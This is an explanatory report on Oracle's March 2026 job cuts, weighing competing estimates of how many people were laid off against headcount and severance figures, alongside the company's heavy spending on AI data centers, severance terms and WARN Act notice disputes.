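# Oracle's 2026 layoffs and its spending on AI data centers

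## Oracle and the job cuts of March 31, 2026

Oracle Corporation is an American software and cloud computing company based in Austin, Texas. On March 31, 2026, it began dismissing thousands of employees around the world by early-morning email, while it was borrowing heavily to build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). In the first days of April, many news outlets reported 30,000 job cuts, including 12,000 in India, but Oracle confirmed neither figure. Its annual report, filed in June, showed about 21,000 fewer employees than a year earlier, but that number covers twelve months and includes people who left for any reason.

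### What Oracle sells

Larry Ellison founded Oracle in 1977 and still chairs its board. The company's best-known product is its database software, which a bank might use to store its accounts or an airline its bookings. Oracle also sells applications for routine work at large organizations, such as accounting, purchasing and personnel records, and a similar package called NetSuite for smaller firms. It moved into health records software for hospitals and clinics by buying Cerner. Servers and consulting make up most of the rest, at 5% and 8% of revenue, according to Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

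The events of March stem from a newer Oracle business, renting out computing power. Oracle equips data centers with servers, and customers pay to use them over the internet. Many of the servers contain graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Oracle was long a minor competitor in this market. According to the Reuters article *Oracle plans thousands of job cuts as data center costs rise* (Babu, 2026), it became a major one within about a year, partly through a $300 billion deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also customers.

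Oracle's fiscal year runs from June 1 to May 31, so fiscal 2026 ended on May 31, 2026. Cloud services, meaning software and computing that Oracle runs for customers in data centers, grew from 37% of revenue in fiscal 2024 to 51% in fiscal 2026. Over the same two years, rented infrastructure grew from 35% to 53% of cloud revenue, overtaking applications.

AI companies rent data center capacity because building it is slow and expensive. A data center needs a site with permits, a large and reliable supply of electricity, networking equipment and chips, and Oracle warns investors that any of these can delay its own projects. A company that rents leaves much of this work and financing to the provider. Oracle signs long leases with the owners of data center buildings and makes large purchase commitments to chip suppliers. It often has to pay them before its customers pay it, and it still owes its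 lease payments if a big customer fails to pay.

### From the first report to the earnings call

On March 5, almost four weeks before the cuts, Ford (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch* that the company was planning to cut thousands of jobs while it paid for its data centers, citing unnamed sources. As Babu summarized the report, the layoffs would reach across the company, could start within the month, and would be broader than Oracle's routine small rounds. Some would affect types of job that Oracle expected to need less because of AI. Two explanations were therefore circulating from the first day, a shortage of cash and work that AI could take over. Oracle had also told its staff that week that it would review many open positions in the cloud division, which in effect slowed or froze hiring there. It declined to comment to Reuters.

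On March 10, Oracle published its results for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, and its executives held their usual call with investors. Readers need three accounting terms to follow what they announced, and the example of a bakery can explain them.

Remaining performance obligations are revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. A bakery with signed orders for forty wedding cakes can expect that money if all goes well, but earns it only when it delivers the cakes. Oracle (2026) reported $553 billion in remaining performance obligations, more than four times the figure a year earlier.

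Capital expenditure is cash spent on things that last for years, which for Oracle mostly means data centers and the chips in them. In December, Oracle raised its forecast for capital expenditure in fiscal 2026 by $15 billion, to $50 billion.

Free cash flow is the cash that operations generate minus capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets. Suppose the bakery takes in $40,000 more than it pays for flour, wages and rent, and then buys a $60,000 oven. Its free cash flow is minus $20,000, which it has to cover from savings or a loan. It may still report a profit, because accountants spread the cost of the oven over the years the bakery will use it. Oracle was in a similar position. It earned $3.7 billion in the quarter, but its operations had generated only $23.5 billion in cash over the previous twelve months, less than half of its planned capital expenditure for the fiscal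 year. In February it had announced that it would raise up to $50 billion from lenders and shareholders, and by the time of the call it had raised $30 billion.

The executives presented all this as growth. Clay Magouyrk, who has been co-chief executive with Mike Sicilia since September 2025, told investors that "it's unprecedented to be scaling capital into a business so quickly" while raising profitability (Fortune, 2026). The executives would neither confirm nor deny layoffs, but Oracle said in its written announcement that AI coding tools had become so efficient that it was reorganizing product development into smaller groups, which could build more software "in less time with fewer people." Oracle did not say how many fewer, or whether it would dismiss anyone.

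A better clue was the restructuring expense in the quarterly report (10-Q) that Oracle filed with the SEC the same month. This is the cost of a reorganization, which at Oracle is mainly severance. On March 5 Ford had reported a projected cost of up to $1.6 billion for the fiscal year. In the filing, the projection was up to $2.1 billion, as Singh (2026) noted for Reuters in *Oracle begins cutting thousands of jobs, CNBC reports*. Oracle had booked $982 million of that in the first nine months of the year, which left about $1.1 billion. A company has little reason to budget that much, mainly for severance, unless it expects to cut many more jobs. Large cuts therefore looked likely, though the filing did not show how many jobs would go.

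### The emails

The cuts began on Tuesday, March 31. Employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries received an email from "Oracle Leadership", with no individual sender named. Neither their managers nor the personnel department had warned them, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees* (2026).

Business Today's *Today is your last working day* (2026) reproduces Oracle's termination email in full. After a sentence about "difficult news," Oracle tells the recipient that it has considered its current business needs and decided to "eliminate your role," and that "today is your last working day." The only cause it gives is a wider reorganization of the company. It does not mention AI, data centers or the need for cash, and it gives no reason specific to the recipient. Oracle thanks the recipient and offers severance once they have signed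 termination papers, which will arrive through DocuSign, an electronic signature service. Because the recipient is about to lose the company account, Oracle asks for a personal email address "immediately." It also forbids the recipient to download or keep any confidential information, and gives a telephone number for questions.

Accounts differ on when the emails arrived. The Next Web reports about 6 a.m. local time in each country. MarketWatch, which obtained a copy from an affected employee, gives 6 a.m. Eastern time. IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoffs* (2026) says staff on the US West Coast received theirs at around 3 a.m., which is the same moment. Oracle therefore probably emailed its US staff all at once, which would make "6 a.m. local time" correct only for the East Coast. Other countries may have had their own schedule, since The Next Web reports that the emails to Canada, Mexico and Uruguay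 came before the main American wave.

Laid-off employees lost access to Oracle's systems quickly, though perhaps not all at the same speed. The email warns that computer, email, voicemail and files "will be deactivated soon." BenefitsPRO (2026), a trade publication for personnel managers, describes people who lost access as soon as the emails went out, while IBTimes UK reports that it happened within hours. Most people would have had little time to say goodbye to colleagues or hand over their work.

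An employee's last working day may come before their last day of employment, and the email promised a separate document with each person's termination date. A federal law on mass layoffs required Oracle to notify the authorities in Washington state, where it reported 491 job losses effective June 1, two months after the emails. Pattanaik (2026), in *Oracle initiates job cuts amid increased AI spending*, reported the notice, which covered the Seattle offices and remote workers in the state. June 1 was also the first day of Oracle's new fiscal year. If the 491 stayed on the payroll until then, they were still employees when Oracle counted its staff on May 31.

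Apart from such a notice, Oracle gave no figure for the job cuts. It declined to comment to Reuters and would not discuss the scale of the layoffs or the reports of further ones. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the cuts numbered in the thousands. The BBC's *Thousands lose their jobs in deep cuts at tech giant Oracle* (2026) cites one employee's estimate of 10,000, based on a drop in active users on Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Investors did not seem alarmed. Singh reported that the shares were up more than 5% that afternoon, although they were still down about 29% since the start of the year.

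### The figure of 30,000 and the annual report

*Letter from Current and Former Oracle Employees of Oracle* (2026), in which a group of dismissed American employees asks for better severance, gives March 31 as the day they received notice. Many retellings date the layoffs to "early April," which is when the figure of 30,000 job cuts circulated. That figure is the top of a range that analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen published before the layoff emails went out, and BenefitsPRO had described it as an estimate of cuts that Oracle was considering.

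On April 1, news outlets began reporting the estimate as fact. In *Today Is Your Last Working Day*, an article in India's Free Press Journal, Kanchwala (2026) stated without qualification that Oracle had laid off 30,000 people worldwide, 12,000 of them in India. IBTimes UK's *Oracle Cuts 30,000 Jobs Globally in Sudden AI Pivot* (2026) put both numbers in its headline and added, near the end of the article, that Oracle had not commented on them. But MarketWatch called the 30,000 an estimate and said nobody outside the company knew whether everyone had been laid off on Tuesday or whether some would be laid off later in the year.

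Oracle published its own count in its annual report on June 22. Its headcount, the number of full-time employees on a given date, was about 141,000 on May 31, 2026, down from 162,000 a year earlier. The difference of 21,000 people, or 13%, is a net reduction, meaning everyone who left for any reason minus everyone who joined.

That difference is the net reduction in staff, not the number of layoffs, although Moon (2026), in *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year*, and Stan (2026), in *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI*, both treated it as the number of layoffs. In a layoff, the employer dismisses someone because it is eliminating their job. Suppose the bakery starts the year with 50 people, lays off eight, loses five more who resign, and hires three. It ends with 40, a net reduction of ten, although it laid off only eight. If it had hired seven, the net reduction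 would have been six, fewer than the layoffs. Oracle's figure also covers a full year, including an earlier round of layoffs in the summer of 2025 that Millward (2026) mentions in *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success*, so it doesn't show how many people received the March 31 email.

In its annual report, Oracle booked $1.84 billion in restructuring and other expenses for fiscal 2026, nearly five times the $374 million of the year before. In the section on business risks, it wrote that its use of AI technologies "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce." Oracle did not give the size of those reductions, and the sentence follows a list of other reasons for adjusting the workforce, including changes of strategy, product changes and acquisitions.

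Oracle started another round of cuts on September 14, 2026, again telling people that "today is your last working day." *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had added $700 million to its restructuring budget the Friday before, bringing the total to about $2.8 billion.

### Four questions in one headline

The Next Web reported in a March 31 headline that Oracle was cutting "up to 30,000 employees to pay for AI data centres." Versions of that claim circulated worldwide, but it combines four questions that need different evidence.

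The main questions about the cuts are how many people lost their jobs, who they were, which countries and kinds of work they were in, what Oracle offered them when they left, why it made the cuts, and what effect the cuts had. The number of job losses can be estimated from an analyst's estimate, a count of Slack users or the difference between two year-end headcounts, but each measures something slightly different. Oracle may have cut jobs because AI now did the work (substitution) or to free money for data centers (reallocation), and both can be true at once. The bank TD Cowen expected the cuts to free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash. According to Stan, Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centers in fiscal 2026 alone, so even if TD Cowen was right, the savings could have covered only a fraction of that spending.

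## How many people lost their jobs

Neither the 30,000 in the headlines nor the 21,000 in the annual report is a count of the people who received the March 31 email. Oracle's severance costs allow a rough check on both numbers. A figure of 10,000 or somewhat more fits those costs much better than 30,000 does.

### How an analyst's range became a count

In a late January 2026 research note on how Oracle might pay for its data centers, analysts at TD Cowen suggested that the company could cut up to 30,000 jobs and sell Cerner, its health records business. Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site that took the details from the technology publication The Register, presented the cuts as a possibility.

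Estimates ranged from 20,000 to 30,000 jobs, or 12% to 19% of the 162,000 employees in Oracle's last published count. A range that wide is about what one would expect from outsiders estimating how much Oracle could cut its costs, since somebody who had seen a list of jobs could have been more precise.

Over the next two months, the numbers stayed the same, but the reports became more definite. On March 12, BenefitsPRO wrote that Oracle "is evaluating" cuts of 20,000 to 30,000 jobs, where the earlier suggestion was only that it could make them. On March 31, The Next Web reported that TD Cowen "has estimated the cuts will hit" that many people, so the range now seemed to describe a layoff already under way. The Next Web also called the range "roughly 18%" of the workforce, which is true only of the top figure, 30,000.

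The next day, Fisher's *Oracle Cuts 30,000 Jobs to Fund Its AI Gamble* (2026) credited the number to "TD Cowen via TNW" and warned that nobody had confirmed it, though the headline stated it without qualification. HR Reporter's *Oracle cuts up to 30,000 jobs worldwide* also relied on The Next Web (TNW). By April 3, a single number had replaced the range, and eWeek's *Oracle Axes Up to 12,000 Jobs in India, Its Biggest Hub* (2026) described "a wider global cull of approximately 30,000 employees."

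The articles that name a source for this figure lead back to TD Cowen, so they don't independently confirm it. The bank could have made a new estimate when the emails went out, but it probably didn't, because both the range and the savings estimate attached to it were the same as before. The analysts' estimate may still be accurate, but it isn't evidence of what happened on March 31.

### The evidence for 10,000, and for 12,000 in India

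The estimate of 10,000 came from the employee who told the BBC about a drop in active Slack users after the emails went out, so it does not depend on TD Cowen. The drop would overstate the number of laid-off employees if contractors also lost their accounts, and understate it if Oracle had not yet closed everyone's account or if some of those laid off hardly used Slack. One employee's observation is weak evidence, but it is more than anyone has offered for the estimate of 30,000.

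Business Today's *Oracle lays off thousands globally, India cuts may reach 12,000* (2026) reported the figure of 12,000 for India by 11:28 p.m. Indian time on March 31, about eight hours after 6 a.m. on the US East Coast. It credited the figure to "media reports" and said only that around 12,000 people were "believed to be impacted." HR Reporter took the same number from The Independent, a British newspaper, which had cited local news reports in India. Neither Business Today's attribution nor The Independent's identifies a document or a person with knowledge of the cuts. Within days the figure also circulated as a range of 10,000 to 12,000, for example in Moneylife's *Oracle Cuts up to 30,000 Jobs Globally* (2026).

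A much lower figure for India received less attention. StartupTalky's *Oracle Cuts Thousands of Jobs in 6 AM Email Shock* reported that the layoffs had affected more than 2,500 people there, and that one source put the total "in the low thousands." StartupTalky is a small site, but it attributes its information to anonymous people familiar with the matter. It puts Oracle's Indian workforce at 50,000, while IBTimes UK puts it at only 30,000. If the lower number is right, 12,000 layoffs would have removed two of every five Oracle employees in the country.

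The Indian figures cannot show which global total is right, because the lower estimates are about as consistent with each other as the higher ones. If Oracle had 50,000 people in India, they made up 31% of its staff. A proportionate share of 10,000 layoffs worldwide would be about 3,100 people, which is "in the low thousands." The higher estimates of 30,000 layoffs worldwide and 12,000 in India are also plausible together, with India bearing 40% of the cuts. A reader who doubts one of the higher figures therefore has reason to doubt the other.

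### What the headcount includes

Oracle publishes its headcount once a year. The change over the year is the difference between the count in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Form 10-K Annual Report* (2025) and the count in the next annual report.

| Full-time employees | May 31, 2025 | May 31, 2026 | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58,000 | 49,000 | 9,000 (16%) |
| Other countries | 104,000 | 92,000 | 12,000 (12%) |
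| Total | 162,000 | 141,000 | 21,000 (13%) |

Oracle's US workforce shrank faster than its workforce elsewhere, although many headlines were about India. Oracle rounds all these counts to roughly the nearest thousand, so each difference could be off by about a thousand.

Oracle does not publish how many people it hired or how many resigned, so the number of layoffs could be well above or below the net reduction of 21,000. For example, if 10,000 people resigned during the year, Oracle would have laid off 15,000 if it hired 4,000, or 26,000 if it hired 15,000. Departures can also include dismissals for poor performance, which are not layoffs. According to Cyprus Mail (2026), Oracle listed performance issues among its reasons for adjusting the workforce.

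Oracle probably has many departures and hires that the net reduction doesn't show. It says its employees have been with the company for about eight years on average. If a workforce stays the same size and everyone is equally likely to leave at any time, that average means about one person in eight leaves each year. In such a workforce, 29% of people would have been there for more than ten years, which is close to the 31% Oracle reports. At that rate, about 20,000 of Oracle's 162,000 employees would leave in an ordinary year, and the company would replace most of them. This is a crude estimate, since Oracle's workforce has not stayed the same size, but it suggests that ordinary turnover is about as large as the whole net reduction. A company with that much turnover can shrink considerably just by leaving jobs empty.

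Oracle hired people during fiscal 2026, possibly in large numbers. It filled 20% of its open positions above entry level with existing employees, which suggests that most of the rest went to people from outside, but it did not disclose how many positions there were. The cloud division did not slow its hiring until March, when three quarters of the fiscal year had passed.

SentiSense's *Oracle Raises Restructuring Budget to $2.1B as AI Reshapes Workforce*, an automated summary for investors, reports that Oracle laid off more than 3,000 people in an earlier round in August and September 2025. This is a weak source for a number, and Oracle's spending in those months suggests that the true number could be higher.

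However, Oracle's headcount may include people who had already been laid off. The June 1 date in the Washington state notice may have applied more widely, because US law generally requires a large employer to give sixty days' notice of a mass layoff. If Oracle used that date throughout the United States, every US worker who received the email was formally an employee until the day after the count. Oracle does not say whether its headcount includes people who have stopped working but remain on the payroll.

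If the count does include the workers laid off in March, their layoffs contributed little or nothing to the US reduction of 9,000, which would have to come from earlier layoffs and from departures that Oracle did not replace. That is possible, but 9,000 is a lot of people to lose in those ways. It seems more likely that Oracle left at least some of the March group out of the count, or that termination dates differed from state to state. Either way, the 21,000 may not be an upper limit on the year's layoffs.

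### Could Oracle have cut 12,000 in India?

Oracle's annual reports show that its headcount outside the United States fell by 12,000, the same number that the press reported for layoffs in India. This does not confirm the Indian figure, because the press figure covers one round of layoffs in one country, while the figure in the reports is the net change over twelve months in every country except the United States. The match makes the Indian figure harder to explain.

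If Oracle laid off 12,000 people in India in March and all of them had left by May 31, they would account for the entire net reduction abroad. But The Next Web also reported cuts in Canada, Mexico and Uruguay, and some people outside the United States must have resigned during the year. Oracle would have had to hire enough people abroad to offset all those other cuts and resignations. If 5% of its 104,000 employees abroad resigned, it would have needed 5,200 new hires, plus one for each person it laid off in other countries abroad.

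A company that normally replaces people who leave could easily hire that many, even in a year when it was cutting elsewhere. Hiring abroad could therefore reconcile the two figures. Late termination dates could also reconcile them, because each laid-off person still on the payroll on May 31 reduces the number of hires needed by one. Notice periods of two or three months are common at Indian technology companies, and a two-month period starting on March 31 would end on May 31. Many of the laid-off Indian employees could still be in the count of 92,000 if Oracle kept them on the payroll through their notice, but not if it paid them for the notice period and ended their employment at once.

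The headcount is therefore consistent with 12,000 layoffs in India, but it isn't evidence for them. A total in the low thousands is the better estimate for now, because it requires no special assumptions about hiring or termination dates and sources support it, though they are anonymous.

### What the severance bill implies

Severance offers another way to check the number of layoffs, because a company that lays off more people generally has to pay more. Oracle recorded $1,779 million in restructuring expenses for fiscal 2026, most of it severance. The better-known figure of $1.84 billion includes $59 million of other expenses. Oracle paid out $1,341 million in cash under its restructuring plans during the year. Cyprus Mail wrote that Oracle had "spent" the $1.84 billion, but that figure is for recorded expenses, some of which may be paid later.

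Oracle recorded much of the expense before March 2026. Its *Form 10-Q* (2025) reports $402 million of restructuring expense for June to August 2025, against $73 million in the same months of 2024. For the nine months to the end of February 2026, Value the Markets' *Oracle Q3 Revenue Surges 22% Amid Strong Cloud Growth* gives a total of $961 million, while CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* gives $982 million. The totals probably differ because CRN's figure covers only the restructuring plan Oracle adopted for fiscal 2026, while the lower figure also includes small downward corrections to older plans. The full-year accounts show a similar gap, with $1,804 million for the 2026 plan and $1,779 million overall.

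Subtracting $961 million from the full-year total leaves $818 million for March, April and May. The layoff plans were already in the news when that quarter began, and the emails went out during it. The table divides both amounts by the three figures in circulation.

| Number of people | Cost per person, all of fiscal 2026 ($1,779 million) | Cost per person, March to May 2026 ($818 million) |
|---|---|---|
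| 10,000 | $178,000 | $82,000 |
| 21,000 | $85,000 | $39,000 |
| 30,000 | $59,000 | $27,000 |

The last column, which is the relevant one for the March emails, can be judged against what a layoff costs. *Oracle begins fresh round of layoffs, India product engineering teams worst hit* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Oracle was offering four weeks of base salary plus one week for every year worked. Someone with the average eight years at the company would get twelve weeks' pay, or about $35,000 on an illustrative salary of $150,000. If Oracle also charged the two months of pay between the last working day and the termination date to its restructuring plan, the cost would rise to about $60,000. Salaries in India are much lower, while European labor laws can make a layoff much more expensive. For a mix of countries, $82,000 per person looks a bit high and $27,000 a bit low,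 but neither is absurd.

Comparing the last quarter with the rest of the year is more informative because it doesn't require guessing anyone's salary. The last quarter, March to May, accounted for 46% of the year's expense. If the average layoff cost the same throughout the year, it also accounted for 46% of the layoffs. That would be about 9,700 people if Oracle laid off 21,000 over the whole year, or about 13,800 if it laid off 30,000. For the last quarter alone to reach 30,000, Oracle would have had to lay off about 65,000 people over the year, or 40% of its workforce, which is very hard to believe given its headcount.

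The assumption of equal costs may be wrong. If the March round fell more heavily on countries with low salaries, the same money would have covered more people. If each of those layoffs cost half as much as an earlier one, the last quarter's share of the year's layoffs would rise from 46% to 63%. That would be about 13,000 people if the year's total was 21,000, or about 19,000 if it was 30,000. Even with this fairly generous adjustment, the estimate for March is below 30,000.

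The timing of the expense is a bigger problem, because a company may have to record severance months before it tells employees they are losing their jobs. Under US accounting rules, a company that has a standing severance plan, or has used the same formula so regularly that employees can expect it, must record the cost once payment is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. If the company instead designs a one-time package for a particular layoff, it generally cannot record the cost until it has told employees what they will receive.

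Oracle seems to be at least partly in the second situation. The termination email, which HR Reporter quotes from The Independent, offered severance under "the terms and conditions of the severance plan," and a formula based on years of service sounds like a standing arrangement. Some of the $961 million from before March may therefore have been for people who learned of their dismissal on March 31. Similarly, some of the $818 million may have been for people Oracle dismissed after May.

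Oracle recorded about $808 million in restructuring expense between June and November 2025. If it laid off only a little over 3,000 people in that period, that was nearly $270,000 per person, far more than its severance formula would produce. Either the 2025 rounds were considerably larger than the press reported, or Oracle had already set money aside for later cuts. Larger rounds in 2025 would leave fewer of the year's layoffs for March, while money set aside for later cuts would allow for more.

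Oracle also still owed $567 million under the 2026 plan on May 31, more than two thirds of what it had recorded in the last quarter. This is consistent with many people from the March round still waiting for their severance, as they would be if their employment ended on June 1. Payment in installments or slow paperwork could also explain the balance, so it is only weak evidence that the headcount of 141,000 includes people Oracle had already told to stop working.

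### The round of September 2026

A round of layoffs began in the United States on September 14 and continued in India. Tech Times UK's *Oracle's Cold 6 AM Layoff Emails Hit Staff* (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many people were affected. Unofficial figures again vary widely. The Pioneer collected several from other Indian outlets. Business Today reported more than 3,000 layoffs worldwide so far, while Moneycontrol, a financial news site, cited internal estimates of 7,000 to 10,000 and a drop in headcount of at least 5,000 to 6,000 over a single weekend. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since a count made on the first day of a layoff will miss people emailed on the second.

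These layoffs came after May 31, so none of them are part of the 21,000. Business Standard's *Oracle begins fresh layoffs as AI infrastructure spending keeps rising* (2026) correctly treats them as an addition to that earlier fall. For accounting purposes, however, they appear to belong to the same program as the March round. Oracle had its "Fiscal 2026 Oracle Restructuring Plan" in place by the summer of 2025, and raised the plan's budget to $2.1 billion in March and to about $2.8 billion on September 11. Fiscal 2026 had ended more than three months before the second increase, so Oracle could no longer charge new layoffs to that year, and the extra $700 million must be for the plan named after it.

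Oracle had recorded $1.8 billion of the plan's cost by May 31, leaving about $1 billion for later, which is more than it recorded in the quarter of the March emails. If each layoff costs about as much as before, the cuts after May could be as large as the March round or larger. The budget Oracle published in June included only about $300 million of that $1 billion, so Oracle had probably not committed to most of the later cuts when it made the March ones. Oracle groups the rounds under one plan for accounting, which doesn't mean that management decided on all of them in advance.

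According to The Pioneer, employee trackers put the total across all these rounds closer to 30,000. Adding Moneycontrol's estimate for September to the earlier reduction of 21,000 gives 28,000 to 31,000. That sum combines a net change in headcount with a gross number of layoffs and covers more than fifteen months, so it doesn't confirm the April headlines, which were about a single round. The Pioneer also cites a Business Today report that Oracle withdrew job offers to graduating students in India. The withdrawn offers won't count as layoffs, but they will make Oracle's next annual headcount smaller than it would have been.

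### The range for March 31

At the low end, CNBC's two sources said thousands of people lost their jobs, and StartupTalky's sources said more than 2,500 did in India alone. A total much below 5,000 seems unlikely unless a large part of the $818 million that Oracle recorded that quarter was for later rounds. Otherwise, each layoff would have cost more than $160,000.

The high end depends mostly on the headcount. If hiring and ordinary departures canceled out over the year, Oracle laid off about 21,000 people, probably at least 3,000 of them in 2025. That leaves at most 18,000 for March. Laid-off employees who were still on the payroll on May 31 would raise this number, and vacancies that Oracle left unfilled would lower it.

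The evidence is consistent with about 5,000 to 20,000 people losing their jobs. The most likely figure is between 10,000 and 14,000, because the Slack estimate is at the bottom of that range and the comparison of quarterly expenses gives roughly the same range. A total of 30,000 is unlikely but possible. Together with the 2025 layoffs, it would mean at least 33,000 over the year, so about 12,000 people would have to be still on the payroll on May 31 or offset by hiring beyond what Oracle needed to replace ordinary departures. It would also mean an average cost of only $27,000 per person, unless Oracle had recorded much of the severance before March.

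## Who was cut and on what terms

Oracle has not disclosed which jobs it eliminated on March 31, but its annual reports break down its headcount by line of business. In fiscal 2026, sales and marketing shrank fastest among the large lines, and research and development lost the most people. The terms for laid-off employees depended mainly on their country and, within the United States, sometimes on whether Oracle classed them as remote.

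### Which parts of the company shrank

Oracle published these counts in its annual reports for the two years.

| Line of business | May 31, 2025 | May 31, 2026 | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | 7,000 (14%) |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | 6,000 (19%) |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | 3,000 (8%) |
| Cloud and software | 29,000 | 26,000 | 3,000 (10%) |
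| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 (8%) |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 (33%) |

Because the headcounts are rounded to the nearest thousand, the percentages for the small lines are almost meaningless. Hardware could have shrunk by 57%, from 3,499 people to 1,500, or by one person, from 2,500 to 2,499. General and administrative staff could have shrunk by anything up to 16%. The rounding matters less for the larger lines. Sales and marketing fell by at least 16.4% and research and development by at most 15.8%, so sales shrank faster whatever the exact headcounts were.

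*Oracle expands voluntary separation program for eligible US workers* (Chowdhury, 2026) treats the 7,000 and 6,000 as eliminated jobs. Like the total of 21,000, however, these figures are net reductions. They may also reflect transfers, since an employee who moves from services to cloud and software lowers one count and raises the other.

The "cloud and software" line probably consists mostly of people who run and support the products, because developers and salespeople are counted on separate lines. The table therefore can't show whether Oracle spared the teams that build its AI data centers.

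### Reports about particular units

Oracle Health, formerly Cerner, does not appear in the table either, because its developers, consultants and salespeople are counted on different lines. The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) reports that the unit lost 8,000 to 10,000 people and attributes the number to TD Cowen. That would be 38% to 48% of the company's net reduction. TD Cowen also estimated the cash savings at $8 billion to $10 billion, so the reported job losses may be a misreading of the dollar estimate.

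There is better evidence that Oracle cut jobs in health records, but it doesn't show how many. Oracle notified Missouri's labor authorities on March 31 of a mass layoff in Kansas City, according to Strauss Borrelli's *Oracle (Missouri) WARN Act Investigation*. Cerner had its headquarters in that area. The previous round of cuts also affected Oracle Health, according to *Oracle, Internal restructuring in World* (2025) by Eurofound, the European Union agency that tracks working conditions and large layoffs.

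On the day of the emails, The Next Web reported cuts of at least 30% to teams in the Revenue and Health Sciences unit and the SaaS and Virtual Operations Services unit. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers use over the internet. The evidence came from posts on Reddit and on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees. By June, The Next Web was writing that some divisions had lost roughly 30% of their staff, and it no longer mentioned the posts. Such posts may well be right about individual teams, but they tend to exaggerate the cuts to a whole unit, because people on teams that lost nobody have less reason to post.

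CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Sales, Engineering, Security* lists laid-off employees' jobs as they described them. Several of these employees worked at NetSuite, including a sales development representative, a senior account manager and a senior regional sales director with about seven years there. Their accounts show that the layoffs reached NetSuite's sales staff, which fits the fall in Oracle's sales headcount, but not how many of those staff were cut.

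Oracle also cut jobs in cloud infrastructure, the business on which it was spending most. Eurofound lists that division among those Oracle cut in September 2025, and Chowdhury reports that the restructuring affected 546 people in its American cloud infrastructure organization, most of them developers, engineers and managers. The Next Web wrote in June that Oracle had largely spared its cloud infrastructure and AI teams and had expanded some of them, which may be true of the March round.

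### Severance and shares in the United States

Oracle offered laid-off US employees four weeks of base salary for the first year of service and one week for each further year, up to 26 weeks. IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoff Cuts Ties With 30,000 Workers* takes these terms from documents seen by Business Insider. Someone with eight years of service would get eleven weeks' pay, or twelve if Oracle also adds a week for the first year. An employee reaches the cap after 23 years. Oracle counts service from the most recent hire date, according to Business Today, so people who left and came back get no credit for their earlier years.

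Other technology companies had recently paid more. Meta's 2025 formula, 16 weeks of pay plus two for each year of service, would give the same eight-year employee 32 weeks. The payments company Block offered 20 weeks plus one for each year, or 28 in this case. Both also provided six months of health coverage. The dismissed Oracle employees wrote in their *Letter from Current and Former Oracle Employees of Oracle* that their insurance ended ten days after the notice.

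For some people the lost shares mattered more than the severance. Oracle pays employees partly in restricted stock units (RSUs), which turn into shares, or "vest", on set dates if the employee still works there. Oracle cancels any unvested RSUs when employment ends. TIME magazine (2026) interviewed a technical writer who had worked at Oracle across three decades and lost $300,000 in unvested shares. By comparison, the maximum severance on an illustrative salary of $150,000 would be $75,000. A software manager told the magazine that shares made up 70% of his pay.

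The employees argued in their letter that RSUs were pay they had already earned, because managers had told them to count the shares as compensation in place of promotions and raises. They asked Oracle to vest any shares that were due within six months of the layoff.

Some also suspect that Oracle selected people because of their unvested shares. One former employee speculated in a Free Press Journal article that an algorithm had targeted senior staff with outstanding stock options. Oracle has not commented on how it chose whom to lay off.

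The closest thing to data on who was cut and on what terms is a survey of 272 laid-off employees. Former staff organized it with What We Will, a worker advocacy group, and TIME published the results. Of those who answered, 62% were over 40, 22% had worked at Oracle for more than 15 years, and 27% had restricted stock units due to vest within 90 days. Chance could produce the last figure. If everyone had one vesting date a year, and the dates were spread evenly, about 25% of people would be within 90 days of theirs at any time.

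The share with long service is somewhat high. Under a simple model of staff turnover fitted to Oracle's published tenure figures, about 15% of employees would have been there for more than 15 years. But people who lost a long career or a lot of stock are more likely to answer such a survey, and TIME warned that the sample may not be representative. Oracle doesn't publish its employees' ages, so there is nothing to compare the 62% with.

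Former Oracle employees may have better evidence on age. When a US employer asks a group of laid-off workers aged 40 or over to waive age discrimination claims, federal law generally requires the employer to give them the job titles and ages of the people it selected for layoff and of those it kept. If Oracle followed that rule, its former employees could pool the lists to test their suspicion that age played a part.

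### Sixty days' notice or nine

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. The notice period runs until employment ends, so an employer can send people home at once as long as it keeps paying them for the 60 days. An employer that gives too little notice may owe workers up to 60 days of pay and benefits.

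People Matters, a trade publication for personnel managers, reported that the affected employees received 60 days of paid leave before their official termination dates. But according to the employees' letter, Oracle treated many people as outside the WARN Act and gave them nine days' notice, which would have ended their employment around April 9.

Most of this dispute is about remote workers. The act generally applies when a layoff at a "single site of employment" cuts at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the staff there, or at least 500 people whatever their share. A layoff can't reach either threshold if each remote worker's home counts as a separate site, but it might if remote workers are counted at the office where their manager works.

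Federal regulations assign people who work away from company sites to the place they report to or get their work from. But the examples in the regulations are salespeople, bus drivers and railroad workers, and courts have disagreed about whether the rule covers people who work from home. The letter's signers want Oracle to apply the rule to them. They also allege that Oracle retroactively classed some people as remote, and that some received no WARN notice while colleagues on the same team did.

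Washington state has its own layoff notice law, which took effect in July 2025. Under that law, layoffs at several sites can count together as one mass layoff, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Workforce Reductions in Washington* (2026). This is probably why Oracle's notice there included remote workers as well as staff at its Seattle offices. Oracle said those offices would stay open, according to CTV News' *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports*.

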